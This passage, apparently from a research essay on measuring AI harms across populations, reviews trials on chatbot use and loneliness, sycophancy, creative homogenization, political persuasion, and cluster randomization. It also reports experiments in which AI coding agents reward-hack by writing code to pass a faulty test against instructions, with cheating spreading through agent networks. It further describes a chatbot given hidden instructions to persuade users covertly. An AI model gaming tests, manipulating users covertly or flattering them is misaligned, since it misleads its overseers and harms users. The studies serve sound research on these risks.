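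The second reply is that providers answer for their own conduct. A pharmacist who sells poison to an obviously angry customer isn't excused because the shop next door would have sold it too. The lawsuits against Character.AI were about what happened on its own service, and it would be odd for the company to argue in its defense that teenagers would have met something worse on a rival app. This is a good argument about blame, but it doesn't change the number of people harmed. Someone who supports harm reduction can also respond that refusing is also a choice, and that providers should answer for its foreseeable consequences.

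The second reply also has a more practical version. The break-even condition treats every other provider's behaviour as fixed, but providers influence one another. In the original example, if one developer refuses while its rivals answer, 30% of users switch and the harms rise from 10 to 12. If all the large developers refuse and only 5% of users seek out an uncensored model, the harms fall to 2. A developer that considered only the effect of its own refusal would answer, but if they all did so, they would cause five times as much harm as if they had all refused.

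The third reply is that the existence of uncensored models doesn't prove that refused users switch to them. Thousands of these models could exist while very few refused users ever try one, and nobody has tracked people after a refusal to see whether they do. This reply is strong against arguments based only on the number of models. It is much weaker when the alternative is another mainstream chatbot, because most of the active users in the survey already had one.

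How much substitution matters therefore depends on the request. If a popular rival will answer it, a developer should assume that a good share of refused users will switch, and ask whether the rival's answer is worse than its own. If every major developer refuses, as most do for the most dangerous biology requests, the remaining sources are harder to use and usually less capable, so refusing is much more likely to lower total harm. A developer could measure substitution by asking a random sample of refused users, a day later, whether they had found an answer and where. People with something to hide might not reply honestly, but people asking about drug doses or sample preparation often would.

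## Trials of repeated use

Most people who get an answer from a chatbot come back, and some have hundreds of conversations with it in a year. A small risk per conversation can then add up. If each conversation has a chance $p$ of causing some serious harm, and the conversations are independent, the chance of at least one harm over $n$ conversations is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

If each conversation has a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm ($p$), a person who has 1,000 conversations ($n$), or about three a day for a year, has about a 9.5% chance of at least one harmful conversation ($P$). An evaluator who ran 1,000 test conversations with the same risk would have about a 90% chance of seeing no harm.

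The formula assumes that every user faces the same risk. Suppose instead that 1% of users face a risk of 1 in 100 per conversation and everyone else faces none. The average risk is still 1 in 10,000, but after 1,000 conversations each, only about 1% of users have been harmed, because the same people have all the harmful conversations.

Independence also fails when one conversation changes the user or what they bring to the next. Someone whose suspicion a chatbot has confirmed may return more certain of it and ask a more loaded question. If the risk of failure climbs steadily from 1 in 10,000 in the first conversation to 1 in 1,000 in the last, the chance of at least one failure over 1,000 conversations is 42%. If the risk starts at the same level but halves every 100 conversations as users learn to be careful, the chance is 1.4%. Testing only the first conversation can't distinguish between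 these cases.

### Harm without an unsafe reply

*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a 2026 article by Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues in a mental health journal, argues that risk often builds over many conversations rather than arising in any one of them. Clinicians report that a minority of users drift over days or weeks towards delusions or a suicidal crisis. A user can get worse, sleeping less, withdrawing from other people and thinking more and more about the chatbot, even if every reply sounds kind and none is overtly unsafe.

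Most mental health tests for AI score a single reply or the last reply in a short scripted conversation. Newer tests often use five turns, but conversations that spiral into harm can last hundreds of exchanges. Morrin and colleagues compare this to an alcohol programme that helps only people who are already jaundiced.

OpenAI published results from 40-turn conversations about suicide and self-harm, in which the August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable replies as the conversation went on. The October version was more stable. Psychosis-bench, a test set with 12-turn scenarios, tracks whether a model confirms a delusion, helps with something harmful or suggests getting help. These tests can detect when a model's replies get worse during a conversation, but not when a user's condition gets worse while the replies stay the same.

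Morrin and colleagues want researchers to measure the user as well. After a conversation, researchers could ask how certain the person feels, whether they would consider evidence against their view and how strongly they want to continue, and later ask how they slept. Clinicians could also collect transcripts, with consent, and link them to health records. Their article also questions abrupt refusals, because people whose therapy ends early tend to have worse outcomes. This is only indirect evidence about chatbots, but it means a reply could score perfectly on a refusal test and still be bad for the person who gets it.

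The argument is plausible, but the deaths the article describes don't illustrate it very well. In one case, a 16-year-old sent ChatGPT more than 3,000 messages about his mental health and suicidal thoughts, and the chatbot allegedly eventually helped him plan his suicide. A good test of single replies should catch replies that help someone plan a suicide. To find out whether harmless-looking replies add up to harm, researchers have to follow people over time and compare them with similar people with different exposure.

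### Measured doses of warmth

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) measured a dose-response curve for a chatbot's personality. They made five versions of Llama 3.1 70B, ranging from cold and formal to strongly "relationship-seeking". The warmest versions joked, claimed to have feelings and confided in the user.

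The researchers set the dose with a steering vector, a list of numbers added to a model's internal activity as it processes text. They multiplied the vector by −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. Steering gave finer control than written instructions, and users couldn't easily undo it by asking the model to be friendlier.

The main trial randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of the five versions of the model. Each person talked to their version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks, either about personal matters or about government policy. Another 1,506 people had a single session with the model and answered questions again about a month later.

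After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points because people had tired of the warm versions and grown to like the cold ones more. A developer who compared them after only one conversation would overestimate the lasting advantage of warmth almost threefold.

Attachment, by contrast, rose over the month. Each week, participants rated how sad they were that their conversations had finished, which the researchers called separation distress. These ratings averaged 6 points higher with the warm versions. They rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, and somewhat faster with the warmer ones. Much of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. Over the same month, participants came to feel less understood by the AI.

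Engagement and attachment both peaked at a multiplier of 0.5 and were lower at 1, where the warmth seems to have put people off. The median model released in 2025 had about the warmth that a multiplier of 0.28 produced. Making such a model a little warmer would probably increase attachment, but so might making an extremely warm one less warm.

The extra attachment brought no measurable benefit to health. The effects here are given in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely people's scores are spread. The difference between the warm and cold versions was 0.00 SD for emotional health (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 SD for social health (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals are narrow enough to rule out all but very small average effects. But the comparison is between two versions of a chatbot, so it can't show whether either is better than no chatbot.

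Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who liked the AI less over time but felt sadder each week when the conversations ended. They called this a dependency profile, and 23% of participants fitted it. One more person fitted the profile for every 23 people who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, a figure epidemiologists call the number needed to harm. It was 11 for warm personal conversations compared with cold political ones.

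Those ratios would mean about 43,000 or 91,000 extra people with "dependency" in a million users. The word is strong, because the method counts only whether each measure went up or down, so someone who became slightly bored and slightly sadder would qualify.

Warmth and flattery are also hard to separate in this trial, because the steering vector made the model more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with the user. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested agreement more directly by giving their chatbots the same instructions about tone and changing only how each responded to the user's views. For three weeks, 1,364 American adults either discussed personal topics every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or were in a control group with no AI.

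Participants who used the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than those who used the neutral one, averaging 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale (0.20 SD). They spent about as much time with other people as the neutral group did. They felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives, which seemed to explain part of the difference in satisfaction. The researchers had labelled social satisfaction as exploratory in advance, so the result needs confirmation in another trial.

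A response that agrees with a user about a quarrel would pass almost any safety test, but in this trial repeated agreement seems to have made users find other people's company slightly less satisfying. Users may not push developers to make the AI less sycophantic. When a separate group of 500 people tried all three styles without labels, 55% chose to continue with the sycophantic one.

### Chosen minutes and assigned conditions

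*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial that MIT and OpenAI ran with 981 people. Participants used ChatGPT with GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined three modes (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with three types of topic (personal, non-personal or open-ended).

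Participants who spent more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable. Because they chose how long to talk, this doesn't show that the chatbot caused those differences. The analysis adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, which helps, but it can't account for events during the month. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more, even if the chatbot had no effect on their loneliness.

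The trial did randomize voice and text, but adjusting for minutes of use partly undoes that randomization. After this adjustment, people who used voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who used text. However, the mode itself affected minutes of use, which averaged 4.4 a day with text and 6.2 with the expressive voice. At six minutes a day, the adjustment therefore compares typical voice users with unusually keen text users, who may differ from them in other ways.

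Loneliness also fell slightly across all nine groups. Every group used a chatbot, so the fall could have been due to holidays or the changing season, as Fang and colleagues point out.

No trial described here randomly assigned people to several amounts of daily use. The British trial compared five levels of warmth, but everyone was asked to talk for about the same time. Advice on heavy use depends most on how harm changes with the amount of daily use, and this is still unknown, including whether some amount is harmless. A trial could measure it by assigning people to 0, 10, 30 or 60 minutes a day, though many would probably not keep to their assigned time.

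### Comparisons with not using a chatbot

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 people either to chat with the companion app Replika or to play word games for at least 10 minutes a day. After 21 days, they found no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. People who saw Replika as more humanlike reported a bigger impact on their social lives, but the trial did not randomize how humanlike Replika seemed to them.

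*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) found that the word games were more habit-forming than the chatbot in a follow-up four weeks later. This is evidence against companion apps being addictive for most people who try them. It is weaker evidence about people who seek them out, because these participants were recruited and paid.

UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a two-week trial by Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues with 296 first-year university students. The students either chatted daily with a bot called Sam, presented to them as a supportive friend, texted a randomly chosen fellow student, or wrote one sentence in a journal. Only the students who texted another student became less lonely. Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners and improved students' mood more than the journal did, but it did not reduce loneliness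 any more than the journal did.

A lonely student would lose nothing by talking to Sam instead of writing in a journal, but would miss a real benefit by talking to Sam instead of another student. The researchers caution that the trial doesn't show that chatbots make people lonelier. They also suggest that a chatbot might help more isolated people, such as some older adults, who have fewer chances to meet anyone.

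A much larger French trial did find harm. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked half of their participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the other half carried on as usual. The first group became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed in mood, and ate more dinners alone. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) puts the number of participants at 12,365 and reports that people found the conversations pleasant.

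These effects could be real but small. The trial's plan, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being*, called for about 8,000 people to finish, enough for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.06 standard deviations. The direction of the results therefore doesn't show that a typical participant became noticeably lonelier.

The French design also changes two things at once. The treatment group used AI more, but they also spent time every day on their feelings and concerns, which the control group wasn't asked to do. The plan lists rumination (dwelling on problems) as one way the conversations could do harm. Without a group that wrote a diary or talked to a friend about the same concerns, the trial can't separate the effect of the AI from the effect of the topic.

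Other trials suggest that the topic matters. In the British trial, people who discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 SD) than those who discussed policy with the same AI. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, personal topics led to slightly more loneliness than open-ended ones, after adjustment for minutes of use. But rumination explains the extra dinners eaten alone less well than another possibility the plan lists, that AI took the place of some human company.

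In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses and checked whether people had used ChatGPT on another device.

Participants who stopped for two weeks became less lonely than the others by 0.10 SD, and met more people in person. Two weeks after the break ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 SD. Their mood, wider wellbeing and time spent working didn't change significantly.

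About 84% of these people said they used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversations collected were about relationships or personal reflection. Some described asking family for recipes or brainstorming with colleagues during the break. Even when people aren't using a chatbot for company, a safe and useful answer, such as a good recipe, may replace a conversation with a relative.

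Loneliness fell more among people who had held an account for longer, but the reduction didn't vary with how much time they had spent on AI each day. Years of use may matter more than daily time. But account age wasn't randomly assigned, so the result could also reflect other differences between early adopters and other people.

This trial has weaknesses too. Participants knew which group they were in, and the two-week group could earn $80 for complying, compared with $5.71 for the control group. The money probably doesn't explain the result, because it should also have improved their mood. But 26% of the control group dropped out, compared with 14% of the two-week group. The researchers had also designed the trial to detect an effect of at least 0.3 SD, and trials that only just detect an effect tend to overestimate it.

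### Why the results differ

| Trial | People | Exposure | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 | Warm AI, weekdays for 4 weeks | Cold AI | No clear difference in social health |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 | ChatGPT, daily for 4 weeks | Other modes and topics | Very small differences in loneliness |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364 | Sycophantic AI, every other day for 3 weeks | Neutral AI | Less satisfaction with social life |
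| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 | Replika, daily for 3 weeks | Word games | No clear difference in loneliness |
| Li and colleagues | 296 | Supportive chatbot, daily for 2 weeks | Journal or human peer | Same as journal, worse than peer |
| Fréget and colleagues | 12,365 | Personal AI conversations, daily for 4 weeks | Life as usual | More loneliness |
| Zhao and colleagues | 625 | No AI for 2 weeks | No AI for 1 day | Less loneliness without AI |

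Many of these results are compatible with one another. A trial with about 92 people in each group, like the Replika one, has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of roughly 0.4 SD if it compares only final scores. Detecting 0.10 SD this way would take about 1,570 people per group. Adjusting for people's earlier scores reduces the number of people needed, but the two small trials would still probably miss an effect as small as the one in the ChatGPT break. Their results make a large average effect within a few weeks unlikely.

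The time of measurement may explain the sharpest disagreement. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) reached the opposite conclusion from the French trial. According to Knowledge at Wharton, loneliness fell about as much after a single 15-minute conversation with an empathetic chatbot as after talking to a person. The benefit appeared again when people had such a conversation every day for a week.

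A conversation can make someone feel better at the time but leave them no better off a month later. In the British trial, warm versions cheered people up more than cold ones straight after a conversation, but the boost shrank over the month and didn't carry over into emotional health. The French participants enjoyed their conversations but became lonelier. So users may honestly rate each conversation highly when it ends, even if repeated use is leaving them worse off.

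Some longer studies found harm or no effect, but at least one found a benefit. PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* reports that students' loneliness fell more with Replika than with standard psychological support activities. If the two groups of students were alike at the start, this is good evidence that some people benefit.

The trials also used different products. The British trial used an open model much smaller than the leading ones, the MIT and OpenAI trial used GPT-4o, and the French participants picked their own tool. These results may not apply to the models people use now. Overall, the trials provide little evidence that daily conversations with a general chatbot reduce loneliness over a month, and the two that changed how much people used AI in ordinary life both suggest a small increase in loneliness.

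### From a small average to a number of people

An effect of 0.10 SD would be hard to notice in one person, but it can be converted into a count of people across a population. Suppose a million people like those in the ChatGPT trial gave up AI for two weeks, and that loneliness scores follow a bell curve. If "very lonely" means scoring at least as high as the loneliest tenth did at the start, 100,000 of them would start out very lonely.

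If everyone's score fell by 0.10 SD, about 84,000 people would still be very lonely, 16,000 fewer than before. This is another example of Rose's prevention paradox, in which a small change for each person makes a large difference across a population. The trial's p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of about 0.01 to 0.19 SD, so the reduction could be anywhere from 2,000 to 29,000 people.

The average doesn't show who changed, however. The same 0.10 SD could come from a tenth of users who each improved by a full standard deviation while nobody else changed at all:

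| Who becomes less lonely | Change for each of them | Fewer very lonely people per million |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.10 SD | 16,000 |
| A random tenth of users | 1 SD | 9,000 |
| The loneliest tenth | 1 SD | 89,000 |

All three rows have the same average effect, but the last has almost ten times as many people leaving the very lonely group as the second. If the last row were true, a warning aimed at lonely users would do nearly as much good as a change for everyone. Researchers can look for such differences in trials by comparing lonely and less lonely participants, and the French plan included this comparison.

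The count also assumes that volunteers resemble other users. People joined the ChatGPT trial only if they were willing to give up AI for $40 a week, and anyone who depended on it heavily might have refused. Such people could benefit more from a break or lose a source of support.

Trials of this size are also poorly suited to detecting the crises that worry clinicians. If daily use caused a psychotic episode in 1 in 10,000 people over a month, the roughly 6,200 people in the French treatment group would have 0.6 such episodes on average, with a 54% chance of none. Even if one happened, the researchers could hardly tell whether daily use had caused it.

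## Group experiments on effects that no single conversation contains

Some properties of a population are counts of individuals, such as the number of very lonely people in a city. A researcher could in principle find each of them, and helping one lowers the count by one. Other properties belong only to a group. For example, how varied or uniform a set of essays is depends on how the essays differ from each other, so it can't be judged from a single essay the way quality can.

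Suppose 100 students write about the same novel with help from the same chatbot. Every student gets a clearer, better-argued essay, but 80 of them defend the same interpretation, so the class loses much of its range of readings. An evaluator who read the conversations one at a time would find nothing wrong.

Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, express this difference mathematically. Let $x$ be the share of people who use the AI. Average quality rises in a straight line as more people use it, from $Q_H$ for people working alone to $Q_A$ for people with AI:

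$$Q(x) = (1-x)\,Q_H + x\,Q_A$$

Variety is the average dissimilarity between two works picked at random. Both may come from people working alone, both from AI users, or one from each, so the formula has three terms:

$$D(x) = (1-x)^2 D_H + 2x(1-x)\,D_{HA} + x^2 D_A$$

In this invented example, two unaided essays differ by 0.8 on average ($D_H$), two AI-assisted essays by 0.4 ($D_A$), and one of each by 0.7 ($D_{HA}$).

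| Share of students using the chatbot | Average quality (out of 100) | Variety |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60 | 0.80 |
| 10% | 61.5 | 0.78 |
| 50% | 67.5 | 0.65 |
| 90% | 73.5 | 0.46 |
| 100% | 75 | 0.40 |

Variety falls by about 0.02 when the first tenth of students start using the chatbot and by about 0.06 when the last tenth do, although average quality rises by 1.5 points in both cases. A small pilot would therefore underestimate how much variety is lost when everyone uses the same model.

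### Better work that is more alike

Researchers had documented this pattern by 2024. According to *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026), Doshi and Hauser found that readers rated AI-assisted stories as more creative, but that the stories were more alike. Anderson, Shah and Kreminski found similar clustering in ideas people produced with ChatGPT. The most extreme figure comes from a 2025 reanalysis of brainstorming data, described in the review *AI and jobs* (2025), in which only 6% of ChatGPT's ideas for a toy were unique, compared with 100% of the human ideas.

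Nguyen and colleagues tested several ways of working with AI. They collected 50 answers for each combination of task and method, and human raters scored their quality. One task asked why the stars might be disappearing one by one. People working alone suggested an artist erasing an illusion, a massive cloud, and aliens draining the stars' energy. Three sample answers from the model all involved a sheet or wave of something like dark matter drifting across the galaxy.

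Using AI generally raised quality but reduced variety. Variety fell most when people copied the model's answer and held up better when the model supplied ideas and people wrote the final text. In the latter case, hypotheses were more varied than those of people working alone, and stories were only slightly less varied. Using five different models and a range of personas also helped preserve variety in most cases. The researchers simulated adoption by mixing answers from separate groups, so the results don't show how variety changes when people choose whether to use AI.

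In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) had participants write metaphors and short explanations of them. The metaphors became more alike when AI suggested them, but not detectably so when people invented their own and AI only polished the explanations. Length may explain why these results differ from Nguyen and colleagues'. A metaphor is so short that it consists mostly of its idea, whereas someone writing a story from an AI idea still has many choices to make.

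Polished work was also more alike than unaided work when Dong and Yakura analysed the metaphors together with their explanations. Raters gave higher scores to writers who received AI ideas, so each writer has a reason to use them, even though doing so makes the whole collection less varied.

One objection is that participants in an online experiment have little reason to be original. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (Jo and Raghavan, 2026) tested this in two trials, with 200 people writing short stories and 400 writing product pitches. Participants with AI could prompt it as often as they liked. Some competed for originality bonuses, while others earned bonuses for technical quality.

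In the larger trial, AI users rewarded for originality wrote more varied pitches than those rewarded for quality. The smaller trial found a difference in the same direction, but it could have been due to chance. In both trials, AI users rewarded for originality still wrote less varied pitches than people writing alone. Real-world incentives, such as competition for a university place, might increase variety more. But people with more AI experience relied on it more heavily and wrote more similar texts, so practice may not solve the problem.

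At least one large experiment found the opposite effect. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (2024), people thought of new uses for an object after seeing examples, some of them from AI. Exposure to AI ideas made the human ideas more varied and left their average creativity unchanged. The formula allows for this. If the dissimilarity between AI-assisted and unaided work in the invented example were 0.9 instead of 0.7, variety would rise as more students used the chatbot, up to a sixth of them, and then fall. A few AI ideas may broaden a discussion, even if one made up mostly of AI ideas would be narrow.

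The answer also depends on which kind of variety researchers measure. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) compares 6,875 essays and finds that AI made some structural features more uniform and others more varied, including the number of perspectives an essay considered. Depth of argument became less varied, but a more specific prompt to the same model reversed that loss.

Less variety is sometimes desirable. A thousand patients who ask about the safe dose of the same drug should all get the same correct answer. Sameness does harm when a group is searching for new ideas, or when everyone relies on one model and it makes a mistake.

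Effects on opinions are harder to judge. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), discussion narrowed the gap between a group's most extreme opinions by 0.56 points when members had prepared with an AI, and by 0.37 in the control condition. The extra narrowing could reflect better understanding or unwanted steering by the AI. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) indicates that AI suggestions for wording messages can make people less likely to sort themselves into like-minded groups, which may be a benefit.

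### Persuasion and close elections

Votes add up person by person, but the result of an election depends on whether the total passes a threshold. A chatbot that changes 49,000 votes may leave the result the same, while one that changes 51,000 may reverse it.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on political persuasion by chatbots, with 76,977 British adults. The researchers instructed 19 models to argue for positions on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. The most persuasive standard model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved their ratings by about 12 points compared with a control group.

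One month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point. Telling models to provide facts and evidence worked better, but the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) finds sizable effects on political behaviour as well as attitudes.

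These participants had agreed to talk to a chatbot, but a campaign would first have to find people willing to do so. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, tried recruiting such people with advertisements on Meta's platforms. In one advertising campaign, which paid people $1 to chat, 8,253 people saw the advertisement and 73 made at least two statements to the chatbot.

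At that rate, showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations. Chen and colleagues had found an effect of roughly five percentage points about five weeks after a conversation, so they estimate 57,000 extra votes, equal to under 0.05% of the people who saw the advertisement. The cost per vote was $48 to $74, depending on how people were recruited, compared with an estimated $100 for conventional video advertising, but conventional advertising was easier to expand.

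The reach needed to change a result follows from a simple product:

$$\text{votes changed} = \text{people reached} \times \text{share who converse} \times \text{lasting effect}$$

Suppose 10 million people vote and one side leads by one percentage point, or 100,000 votes. Switching 50,000 voters would produce a tie. If a persuasive conversation has a lasting effect of five percentage points, a million people, or one voter in ten, would need to have one. Showing the advertisement to all 10 million would produce only about 88,000 conversations and 4,400 changed votes. Even that estimate is generous, because it treats a change of opinion about one policy as a change of vote.

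A company that already runs a popular chatbot wouldn't need advertisements to try to persuade its users. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what such a company could do in secret. In the study, 3,160 American voters spent four weeks getting used to a purpose-built chatbot, followed by an eight-week experiment. For some participants, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation.

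The hidden persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations. At the end of the experiment, some of the participants who had used the ordinary chatbot had one openly persuasive conversation, which shifted their attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. The hidden persuasion shifted support for a payment of $1,500 a month by an estimated 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for the openly persuasive conversation.

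This supports the objection that laboratory experiments leave out the competing demands of ordinary life. Even after the researchers added news and conversation prompts about economics, 40% of the people assigned to hidden persuasion never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. Lack of exposure explains only part of the gap, though. The estimated effect on people who received the chatbot's arguments was still only 0.068 standard deviations, perhaps because a passing mention is much weaker than a full argument. People assigned to hidden persuasion also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

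Velez and colleagues acknowledge that a small effect could still matter in a close election. If half of the 10 million voters used such a chatbot and 1% of them switched sides, their 50,000 votes would be enough for a tie. But the interval around the 1-point estimate runs from −1.6 to 3.7, so the true effect on votes could be zero. The chatbot also argued against each person's existing view, whereas a company trying to swing an election would push everyone the same way and gain little from people who already agreed. The researchers also chose basic income partly because they expected opinions about it to be easy to change.

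### Interference and whole-group trials

Someone persuaded by a chatbot may persuade a friend. If the friend is in the trial's control group, this interference changes the control group too, so the researchers will underestimate the chatbot's effect.

*Graph Cluster Randomization* (Ugander, Karrer and colleagues, 2013) illustrates the problem by imagining two parallel universes, one where everyone gets a new product and one where nobody does. An ordinary trial samples both universes at once only if people don't affect one another. Otherwise, the two groups influence each other's behaviour, so neither group shows how people would behave in its universe.

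Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, compares this to asking one person to stop smoking in a cramped building full of smokers. That person still breathes everyone else's smoke, so the trial would underestimate the benefit of everyone stopping. Felton calls the first change a local intervention and the second a global one. In a simple model, a person's outcome is

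$$Y_i = c + a\,z_i + b\,s$$

Here $z_i$ is 1 if the person uses the product and 0 if not, $s$ is the share of their peers who use it, and $c$ is the outcome when nobody does. The effect of one person's use is $a$, but the effect of everyone's use is $a + b$.

Suppose every student in a school uses a companion chatbot. Each spends one hour less a week with friends because of their own use ($a$), and three hours less because their friends are busy with theirs ($b$). If researchers randomly choose half of the students to stop, both halves gain an hour and a half because more friends are available. The half who stopped gain one more hour, and the trial detects only this difference. If the whole school stopped, everyone would gain four hours. Recruiting more students would only make the estimate of one hour more precise.

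The trial in which ChatGPT users gave up AI for two weeks has this limit, because most of the people around them presumably kept using it. The effect of a whole community stopping could be larger, or it could be smaller if, for example, some of the benefit of stopping came from getting help from colleagues who still had AI.

The usual remedy is cluster randomisation, which assigns everyone in a school, village or workplace to the same condition. Social networks have no clear borders, so Ugander and colleagues divide a network into clusters of closely connected people and randomise whole clusters. They then estimate the effect from people who share a condition with all or enough of their contacts.

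This solution is expensive because people in the same cluster resemble one another. With $k$ clusters of $m$ people each, the trial is about as informative as an individually randomised trial with

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{km}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

people, where $\rho$ measures how similar people in the same cluster are. Twenty schools with 500 students each have 10,000 students. If $\rho$ is only 0.02, they provide about as much information as 900 students whom researchers randomised one by one. As *Estimating Treatment and Spillover Effects with the Ego-Cluster Experimental Design* (2026) points out, clusters can also differ in hidden ways that randomisation fails to balance.

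Students also have friends at other schools, and many might ignore an instruction to stop. Felton adds that even a school-wide trial would miss changes in larger institutions, such as newspapers that adapt what they publish to social media. Felton still considers cluster trials a promising way to study widespread access to generative AI, because an ordinary trial can't measure these group effects at all.

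Some group-level effects occur without interference. The writers in Nguyen and colleagues' study worked separately and never saw one another's stories, so researchers could assign them individually as long as they measured variety across the whole set of stories. But if students read and borrow from one another's essays, researchers need to randomise whole classes.

### Cheating among AI agents

Parallel populations are much easier to create when their members are AI agents, because researchers can make hundreds of copies and control what each one sees. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent had a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct solution would fail. The agent could act honestly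 by submitting correct code or reporting the fault, or it could cheat, against its instructions, by writing code just to pass the faulty test.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' work that showed whether the automatic check had accepted it. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. An evaluator who tested this model alone would have badly underestimated how often it cheats in a team.

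Rejecting a cheat helped less than one might expect, since other agents could still learn from it how to pass the test. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat also cheated.

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours, without any labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round after it first cheated to 30% three rounds later. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When planted honest agents posted warnings, only 12% of agents were cheating after three rounds.

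The gap between 44% and 2% doesn't prove that cheating spread between neighbours, because some problems may be easier to cheat on, and agents working on those would also have more cheating neighbours. Stronger evidence comes from experiments in which Vaid controlled what was in the record. Adding a single accepted cheat to the record raised cheating from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% for another OpenAI model.

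When cheating spreads this way, small differences between agents can greatly change how much of it occurs. Suppose six agents see each act of cheating, and each has a 10% chance of copying it. Each act then leads to 0.6 more on average, and cheating dies out. At 30%, each act leads to 1.8 more, and cheating grows until few new agents are left to copy it. A developer who cut the chance from 30% to 10% could therefore prevent much more than two thirds of the cheating. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) analysed when reward hacking grows, persists or dies out, and found that agents built on small open models could induce it in agents built on stronger commercial models.

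Vaid's experiments had some null results. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated after seeing an accepted cheat, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Team size alone did not lead agents to cheat, since only 2 of 159 agents in teams of 256 cheated when the record was empty.

The ranking of models may not hold elsewhere. Vaid notes that Hu and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. Group size may also matter more for other behaviours. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) reports that models playing a simple coordination game developed biases that the individual models lacked, and that these biases changed unevenly with group size. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) finds that larger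 groups, of up to 500 agents, are at least as prone to drift into a misaligned shared opinion as groups of 50.

Agent experiments can also leave out competing influences. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and most of the experiments began with a planted cheat. A company's agents might face hidden tests and human reviewers, which would make cheating less rewarding. But they might also share a code repository for months, which would give each accepted cheat far more chances to spread.

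## Usage records from deployed systems

Companies that run chatbots have records of conversations that no researcher arranged, whereas in an experiment researchers choose the participants and usually the topic. The records also cover far more people than any trial could. More than a billion people use ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). A problem affecting 1 in 10,000 of them would be too rare for most trials to detect but would still affect more than 100,000 people.

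### How companies estimate rare events

A company can't have staff read everything its users write, so it usually estimates how common a problem is from a random sample of conversations. A classifier, now often a language model with written instructions, labels each conversation in the sample, and people then label some of the same ones to check the classifier. The company multiplies the rate in the sample by its total number of users or conversations.

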